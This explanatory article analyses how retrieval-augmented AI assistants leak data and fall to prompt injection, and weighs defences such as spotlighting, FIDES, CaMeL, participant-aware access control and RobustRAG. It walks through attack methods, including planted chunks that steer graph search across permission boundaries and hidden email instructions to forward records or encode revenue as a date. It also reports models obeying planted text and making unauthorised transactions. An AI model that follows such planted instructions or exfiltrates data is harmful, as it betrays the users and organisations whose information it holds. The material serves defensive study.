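Some RAG systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph, which connects each chunk to the people, companies and other things it mentions. After the vector search finds some chunks, the software follows these connections to other chunks that mention the same things. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

The connections can also cross a permission boundary. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, gives the example of an engineer at a company called Acme, who asks what a login service depends on. The vector search returns Acme's own documents, which lead to a supplier called CloudCorp. A confidential report by another company in the same system also mentions CloudCorp, so the software adds that report to the engineer's context. The path has two steps:

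permitted chunk → CloudCorp → forbidden chunk

The graph's entry for CloudCorp has no owner, so it has no permissions. The software that follows the links is a confused deputy, because it can read the whole graph while acting on behalf of a user who can't.

Thornton measured how often this happens when the vector search checks permissions but the link-following step doesn't. He writes that widely used frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, work this way. Nobody had planted any text in these tests:

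| Collection | Questions that brought in forbidden text | Forbidden items per question | Items left after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented documents from four organisations | 334 of 350 | 16 of 110 | 56 |
| 50,000 Enron emails from five departments | 139 of 200 | 7.1 of 45 | 25 |
| 887 sections of annual reports from four industries | 17 of 200 | 0.4 of 39 | 22 |

With vector search alone, no question brought in forbidden text. The leaks came entirely from the added step.

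The table shows how often the search crossed a boundary, not how much harm it did. Thornton counted any text from another organisation or department as forbidden, even if it was labelled "public". In the Enron collection, 92 per cent of the emails had that label, so many of the leaked ones were probably routine. The annual reports are all public documents, with each industry treated as a separate organisation. The paper also describes half of the Enron questions as adversarial in one place and all of them as benign in another.

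Keeping a list of shared suppliers and staff would not prevent all of these leaks. In 175 of the 334 leaks among the invented documents, the connection wasn't one of these known shared names. The software had also linked documents through dates, sums of money and general business terms. When Thornton built the collection without any deliberately shared names, 93 per cent of the test questions still leaked.

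*SeedER* (2026), which studies efficient search in such graphs rather than permissions, finds that following every link from a few starting records soon reaches a large share of the graph. In one graph with more than a million records, this took two steps on average. A user's permission to read the starting records is therefore little evidence that they may read what the search finds from them.

Thornton's remedy is to check permissions again after following the links and before giving anything to the model. This reduced the leaks to zero in all three collections, as expected, because the check removes exactly the items that the study counts as leaks. The more informative result is that the check did not increase the median search time among the invented documents, which was 26.5 milliseconds with the check and 26.7 without it. The model also received 56 permitted items, compared with 10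 from vector search alone.

The check discarded every entry for a person, company or other linked thing, because these entries have no owner. Thornton proposes, but hasn't tested, a finer rule that would let the search pass through a shared entry if the user's organisation also mentions it, and would then check the document the search reaches. Both rules depend on correct labels. Changing up to 5 per cent of the sensitivity labels at random caused no leaks, but this test left intact the ownership labels, which the check relies on most.

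Thornton also tried planting between 9 and 20 chunks to steer the search across the boundary. Without the second check, all ten questions in each test leaked. The attacks added little here because nearly every question leaked without them, but they might matter more in a collection with fewer natural links. One attack plants text that mentions names from both organisations, which creates a connection for the search to follow. The text doesn't need to contain instructions for the language model to obey.

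### Why one fault creates two risks

Let V be the set of documents that policy lets a particular user see through the assistant, and let R be the set that retrieval can return for that user. (R describes what the software does here, whereas R(u) in the Slack example described what a person may read.) Ideally R equals V, but all the faults above make R larger than V.

Suppose V contains 2,000 documents by 40 authors, and R contains those documents and others, 10,000 in all, by 400 authors:

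| | Allowed by policy (V) | Returned by retrieval (R) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Authors | 40 | 400 | 360 |

The first row is the leak. The user can get answers based on 8,000 documents that they shouldn't see. With A(X) for the authors of the documents in a set X, the second row is

|A(R) \ A(V)| = 400 − 40 = 360

which is the number of people who wrote nothing that the user may see, but whose text can now enter the user's context. Each of them has gained a way to inject instructions. The same 8,000 documents cause both problems, because the model reads every retrieved document both as information and as possible instructions.

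The excess also makes each successful injection more damaging. In GeminiJack, planted text made the assistant run new searches chosen by the attacker. Those searches draw on R, so an attacker who reaches a junior employee's assistant could steal board minutes that the employee was not supposed to see. If every author could target every document, the number of possible author-document pairs would rise from 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 to 400 × 10,000 = 4,000,000, a fiftyfold increase in opportunities, though not necessarily in successful attacks.

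The figure of 360 is the less certain of the two, because some of these authors may have had another route, such as an email to the user or a file shared with the whole company. The excess still helps such people hide their text, since the user can't open the folder that contains it. The excess matters most in systems that keep groups strictly apart, such as one that serves several companies from the same index.

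A leak doesn't always let many more people put text in front of the model. In the Copilot email fault, the user had written most of the exposed emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the threads presumably included incoming messages too, but their senders could already reach the user's inbox. In the GitHub case, however, the leaked text included work by authors all over the world, some of whom could no longer publish it on the original site.

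If Larkfield only hid forbidden passages from the finished answer, the user would see less of the 8,000 documents, but text from the 360 authors could still reach the model. To remove both risks, Larkfield has to keep the forbidden documents out of the model's context.

### A correct search can still return an attack

If Larkfield repaired every fault, R would equal V. The user would no longer see forbidden documents, and the 360 further writers could no longer use them to inject prompts. The 40 people who wrote permitted documents still could. If those documents included emails, some of the 40 could be strangers, and more strangers could join them by emailing the user. EchoLeak used an email addressed to its victim, who was permitted to read it.

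To keep such text away from the model, a company has to make R smaller than V, so that the assistant doesn't use some things the user may read. Microsoft is introducing a DLP rule that does this for email. According to Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, the rule stops Copilot from using any message from a domain the company hasn't listed as its own. The article describes this as effective against injections sent by email.

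Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) lists the rule for preview in June 2026 and general availability in June 2027. An earlier version of the notice gave August 2026 as the end of the rollout. The rule is off by default, and Microsoft says it is meant to reduce the risk that "untrusted or externally sourced content" influences answers. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that when the rule excludes something, Copilot shows the user a message that an organisational policy has restricted some content.

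The rule goes by the sender's domain, but a message can include text written by someone outside that domain. If a Larkfield employee forwards a supplier's email to a colleague, the message comes from Larkfield's own domain, so Copilot could presumably use it, including whatever the supplier wrote.

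## Defences: filters, model training and tracking where text came from

Blocking outside email from an assistant keeps out customers' questions as well as strangers' attacks. Larkfield's support staff need an assistant that reads what customers write, so the company has to let the text in and limit its effects. The company can try to detect or mark planted instructions, choose a model whose developer has trained it to ignore them, or build the surrounding software so that a model that follows them can do little harm.

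### Filtering and marking

An injection classifier reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails, which read like ordinary business requests. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases.

Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, lets the retrieved text through but marks it as data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts markers before and after the text. Marking inserts a special symbol throughout it, for example in place of every space, so that every part of a long passage is marked. Encoding converts the whole passage into a notation that the model can decode. In each version, the operator tells the model not to obey the marked text. The paper reports that spotlighting significantly reduced the success of attacks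 across several tasks and models.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested a form of spotlighting on email by inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. The markers were meant to label the text, but they seemed to help mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to take them as commands. The model could still summarise most emails well. The researchers expected the method to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If their explanation also holds for other models, spotlighting works more by scrambling text than by labelling it, and an attacker could look for wording that still works after the markers are inserted.

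Spotlighting adds little overhead, and it doesn't require knowing who wrote a passage, because the software can track which text it retrieved. But it marks Larkfield's own refund policy the same way as a stranger's email.

Google combines many defences in Workspace, its office software. According to Gavish, it collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers and published reports. Staff reproduce each attack, and a program generates variants of it. Google retrains its classifiers on some of these variants and tests them on others. It also uses the attacks to revise the instructions of language models that act as defences, and to train Gemini to ignore planted commands.

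Some of Google's defences are fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. The software asks the user to confirm certain actions, cleans up web addresses and restricts which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Google can change these rules with a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model.

Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. The test is sensible, but Gavish doesn't publish the results, so nobody outside Google can tell how much each layer contributes.

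People who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without reading. Confirmations also help less if the model decides when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests a policy that tells the model when to seek approval. In deliberately difficult office tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0 per cent of the time without the policy and 7.4 per cent with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy made no clear difference to data leaks, which occurred 4.3 per cent of the time without it and 4.5 per cent with it. These tasks used ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so the figures aren't injection rates.

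Layering defences helps because an attack has to get past all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one check on text coming into the model and another on actions going out. If each missed 10 per cent of attacks, and their errors were unrelated, only 1 per cent would get past both. But the errors may well be related. A malicious email that looks like a normal request to forward an invoice might pass the first check, and forwarding the invoice might then pass the second because it looks normal too.

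### How often current models obey planted text

Developers also train models to resist injections. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write malicious instructions, and trains its models to ignore them and complete the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

Tests with other people's attacks are more informative. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents leak or destroy data, or send money. Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes built a benchmark from these attacks. Anthropic reports results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI on 1,810 attacks. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

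| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had attack success rates between 24 and 53 per cent after 15 attempts. Comparing OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's requires some caution, because OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection. In 23 per cent of the Fable 5.1 runs, another safeguard passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made almost no difference to the success rate.

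These are very large improvements on the models in the laboratory tests of planted documents. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through its screen, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent. The results are especially encouraging for document assistants, because the rate was 0.0 per cent in the scenarios where the model called tools, which are closest to an assistant searching a company's files.

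However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models. Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. An attacker who can practise on Fable 5.1 could therefore succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks did. The benchmark also counts only harmful actions, so it wouldn't detect a model that repeats a false sales figure from a planted report.

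If the attempts were independent and each had a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Fable 5.1, with p at 0.1 per cent, the formula gives 1.5 per cent after 15 attempts, slightly above the measured 1.0 per cent. It is far off for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model whose results VentureBeat reported in February 2026. In tasks that used a computer's screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. At least one of ten independent attempts would have succeeded about 86 per cent of the time, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others, and an average success rate doesn't show this.

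Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected number of successes is one. But if the recipients use the same model and ask similar questions, the email may well work on many of them or on none.

### One labelled email

Some designs assume that the model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, and restrict what happens next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Microsoft's FIDES. FIDES attaches two provenance labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

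When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Trusted text combined with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dee} = {Ben, Carl}

An integrity label can also list everyone who could have written a document, instead of just marking it "trusted" or "untrusted". When a model summarises two documents, the system labels the summary with both lists combined, because anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary.

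Suppose Marta in Larkfield's support team asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to Priya, the support manager. One email comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to forward customer records to an outside address.

An ordinary assistant puts all three emails into its context and then decides what to do, so the stranger's instruction can influence that decision. FIDES gives the decisions to a planner, a model that normally doesn't see untrusted text:

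| Step | What the planner sees | Where the stranger's text is |
|---|---|---|
| Marta makes the request | The request | In the mailbox |
| A tool fetches the emails | A placeholder for each email's text | In storage, labelled untrusted |
| A separate model writes the summary | A placeholder for the summary | In the separate model's context |
| The planner sends the summary to Priya | The same placeholder | Possibly in the summary |

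The separate model reads the stranger's instruction and may try to follow it, but it has no tools and can only write text. FIDES labels its summary untrusted because one of the emails was untrusted. Before the message is sent, a program checks it against a policy. A suitable policy requires the choice of tool and recipient to be based on trusted data, but allows untrusted data in the message itself. Marta named Priya as the recipient, and the planner's context contained no untrusted data when it chose to send the message, so the program allows it.

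If the planner opened the stranger's email, its whole context would become untrusted. The program would then block every attempt to send a message, including the one Marta had asked for. This is crude, but it works even if the planner follows the stranger's instruction.

The confidentiality label may still block the summary. Suppose only the sender and Marta may read each email, and the three emails come from different people. Only Marta may then read the summary, so a strict confidentiality policy would stop it from reaching Priya. Costa and colleagues discuss a looser policy that permits such a disclosure if the decision to make it depends only on trusted data, because the disclosure was then probably intentional. Larkfield would need a similar policy, because a support manager needs to see summaries of customers' emails.

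Some tasks require the planner to use information from an email. If Marta asks for a calendar entry whenever someone requests a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether an email contains a request. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. The stranger can then influence one binary choice, a risk that a policy can allow. Another query extracts the meeting details, which go into the calendar through a placeholder.

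### Zero successful attacks, with exceptions

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. An ordinary planner using GPT-4o allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them.

This zero depends on what counts as an injection. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks on the full system, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. They exclude, for example, attacks that change text but not the assistant's actions. In Marta's case, the stranger could make the summary leave out a complaint or include a false claim. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could cause an empty summary, and suggest that a stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too. That would prevent the assistant from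 sending summaries of outside emails.

Costa and colleagues also treat the answer shown to the user as harmless by default. This would be unsafe in a product like the ones in EchoLeak and GeminiJack, where the answer contained the image that sent out the data. They say the program can check answers as well as tool calls when necessary, but a company would have to remember that displaying an image can send data out.

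Even then, FIDES controls only direct flows of data. An outsider who can see which tools the assistant uses, or in what order, may be able to infer something about the data from this. Preventing that would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the assistant has read anything confidential, which the researchers considered too restrictive.

The main cost is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. The table gives the share it completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

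| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected planner completed 84 per cent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 per cent. An ordinary planner with the checks added completed only 42 per cent, so the placeholders recover some of the lost usefulness. FIDES completed about as many tasks when under attack as when not, which suggests that attackers couldn't easily use the checks to stop it from working.

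Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which confused placeholders or opened data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 per cent, and current models would probably do better. But a better model can't recover the tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks involved following instructions in a file, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks the payment, as intended, because the file is untrusted. In banking and Slack, more than 40 per cent of tasks required the planner to base its actions on retrieved data, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. Restricting answers to a few options might allow some of these tasks, but the researchers didn't test that feature.

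### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any retrieved text. For Marta's request, the program would fetch the emails, get a summary of them from a second model and send it to Priya. The stranger's email can affect the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards customer records.

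CaMeL also labels inputs by source and checks each tool call against a policy while the program runs (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). An ordinary sandbox that permits email would let an assistant send stolen data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents came from.

CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, a language developers already know. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, this makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, because Python programs can change the type of their data and jump to other code after an error. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. The plans must also account in advance for what the assistant will find, so the design is poorly suited to requests such as "deal with whatever these emails ask for".

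### Checking every recipient

Bhatt and colleagues argue that an attack can succeed without changing CaMeL's plan. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob suggesting a meeting. The email contains a hidden request to look up a project's revenue and express it as a date. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice reviews the draft, sees a reasonable date and sends it.

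The fixed plan doesn't prevent this, since Alice did ask for a reply that uses her documents. An output filter that looks for revenue figures finds none. Bhatt and colleagues say that hiding the number this way can also defeat CaMeL's policies, but they don't report a test. Their claim seems doubtful for any system that labels a model's output according to everything the model read. Under the rules of FIDES, for example, the draft would keep the revenue document's list of permitted readers even if the draft contained only a date. Bob isn't on that list, so a confidentiality policy would block the message.

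Participant-aware access control, their own solution, applies the check earlier. If C is the set of documents in the context, the rule for a reply to Bob is

C ⊆ R(Alice) ∩ R(Bob)

where R(u) is again everything that user u may read. The revenue document never reaches the model, so the model can't leak it in any form. If Alice copies in a colleague, the software has to check that person's permissions as well. In a shared document, it has to check everyone who can read the document.

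The software can also ask Alice for permission to use a document that Bob can't read, with a question such as "Use the Project X revenue report in a reply to Bob?" This is a better confirmation than showing her the draft, because a draft that says "How about 7 May?" doesn't show that the assistant used the report. When the assistant sends replies without review, the proposal is to exclude the document.

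The rule excludes nearly everything for outside recipients. A Larkfield customer who asks for a delivery date can't read the delivery schedule, so the assistant would need Marta's approval before using it. If she had to approve every reply, she would probably start doing so without looking.

The rule doesn't help if the attacker isn't a recipient, so it wouldn't have stopped the Slack attack or EchoLeak. Bhatt and colleagues publish no benchmark for the retrieval rule. Microsoft has deployed the related rule for training, which lets a customer's employee use a fine-tuned model only if they're allowed to read every document in its training data.

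### Answering from each passage separately

FIDES and CaMeL allow a planted passage to distort an answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, without seeing the others, and a program combines the answers.

Simple voting doesn't work well because the same answer can take many forms, such as "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest". In one version of RobustRAG, the program therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. If n answers contain something other than "I don't know", it keeps the keywords that appear in at least

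min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing any passages.

Suppose a Larkfield employee asks how long the warranty on a coffee machine lasts. Five genuine passages lead to the answer "two years", a planted one leads to "six months", and the other four are irrelevant, so n is 6 and the threshold is 1.2. The program keeps "two years", which has a count of 5, and drops "six months", which has a count of 1. However persuasive the planted passage is, it can't add more than one to any count.

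If only one genuine document gives the warranty period, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.4, so the method keeps both answers. This could happen often in a company, where a rule may appear in only one policy document. Xiang and colleagues state that the method needs more useful genuine passages than malicious ones.

A second version combines the answers while the model is writing them. The model predicts the next token with each passage separately, and the program adds up the probabilities for each candidate token. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so again no single passage can dominate. For longer texts, if the top two totals are close, the program uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

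Limiting each passage's influence lets the researchers prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. With one planted passage among ten, they could prove this for 38 per cent of Mistral 7B's answers to RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. Without an attack, the model answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly with the defence and 69 per cent in an ordinary RAG system. The defence did better than the guarantee against the attacks they tried. On Natural Questions, injections against Llama 2 succeeded in 93 per cent of cases without the defence and 10 per cent with the keyword version of it.

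RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer, and long answers got worse. Mistral's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and 64.8 with RobustRAG's keyword version. Its guarantees no longer hold when half the passages are malicious. All the models tested are old, and each test used at most 100 questions. The researchers also didn't test questions that need several passages together, such as whether a customer's contract qualifies for a discount in the current price list.

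The tests covered false answers rather than theft, but isolation should make theft harder too, because the model has no other passage in its context to leak while it reads the stranger's email. Isolation would no longer protect the company if the model could search for more documents while reading that email.

### When nobody knows the writer

Each defence needs different information, and the index holds only some of it:

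| Defence | What it has to know | Is it in a typical index? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Which text the search retrieved | Not needed, the software knows |
| Participant-aware access control | Who may read each item | Yes, in the ACL |
| FIDES and CaMeL | Whether to trust the source of the text | Rarely |
| RobustRAG | Whether passages come from different people | Rarely |

Participant-aware access control is the easiest defence to add to an existing index, because connectors already copy the list of readers. It inherits any mistakes in that list, such as a folder mistakenly shared with the whole company.

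RobustRAG appears to need no source labels, but its protection assumes that one attacker can't supply many of the retrieved passages. It gives each passage one vote, regardless of who wrote it. EchoLeak's long email was designed to be split into many chunks, and if a search retrieved six of them, the sender would have six votes. To give each writer one vote, the software would have to know who wrote each chunk.

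The evaluation of FIDES avoids the labelling problem. AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company has to label fields without knowing which ones attackers will use.

Larkfield could ask a language model to guess missing labels. *ARBITER* (2025) gives some idea of how reliable this might be. It uses language models to help decide whether a person's role allows them to see retrieved information, and it was right 85 per cent of the time on an artificial dataset. *ARBITER* finds that this isn't good enough for deployment. Guessing whether a stranger wrote a passage is a different and possibly harder task, since the stranger can imitate an employee.

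The safer choice is to treat text as untrusted unless the company can establish who wrote it. At first, almost everything in Larkfield's index would be untrusted. The assistant could still answer questions, as long as its answers couldn't load outside images or otherwise send data out. It would need a person's approval to act on what it had read. Larkfield could then restore abilities one source at a time, perhaps starting with a wiki that records every edit.

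The opposite default, trusting everything in Larkfield's own systems, is more convenient but much more dangerous. Entries from Larkfield's public form would then count as trusted, so FIDES would let through an attack like ForcedLeak even if it applied its checks correctly.

Text can also lose its correct label when it is copied, as with Bob's memo in ConfusedPilot. If the index labels the summary Priya receives as Marta's text, an attack that failed in Marta's session could succeed in Priya's.

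### Can injection be solved?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI similarly warned in December 2025 that attacks on its Atlas browser agent were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

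Costa et al. and Bhatt et al. are more optimistic. They want fixed rules to guarantee that certain harms can't happen, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

These positions are closer than they sound, because David C doubts that anyone can stop a model from being fooled, and FIDES is not presented as a way to do so. He recommends safeguards outside the model and cites CaMeL as an early example. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an assistant's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, an assistant that opens a stranger's email could do very little, because it would have only the privileges Larkfield would give that stranger.

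The harder disagreement is about how far these guarantees hold in practice. A proof about FIDES or CaMeL covers only the flows that the designers modelled, and an attacker will look for one they left out. Two of the controls that failed in EchoLeak, the link filter and the list of permitted image servers, were also fixed rules. Fixed rules are still better than relying on the model's judgement, because a company can permanently block a flow that the designers missed.

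The guarantees also cover some harms much better than others. Fixed rules can stop an assistant from sending customer records to a stranger, because software can check the recipient without understanding the message, but they can't in general stop it from repeating a false statement, because no label shows whether a statement is true. RobustRAG can help if enough genuine passages give the right answer, but if Larkfield has only one document on a subject, an employee still has to open it and check who wrote it.
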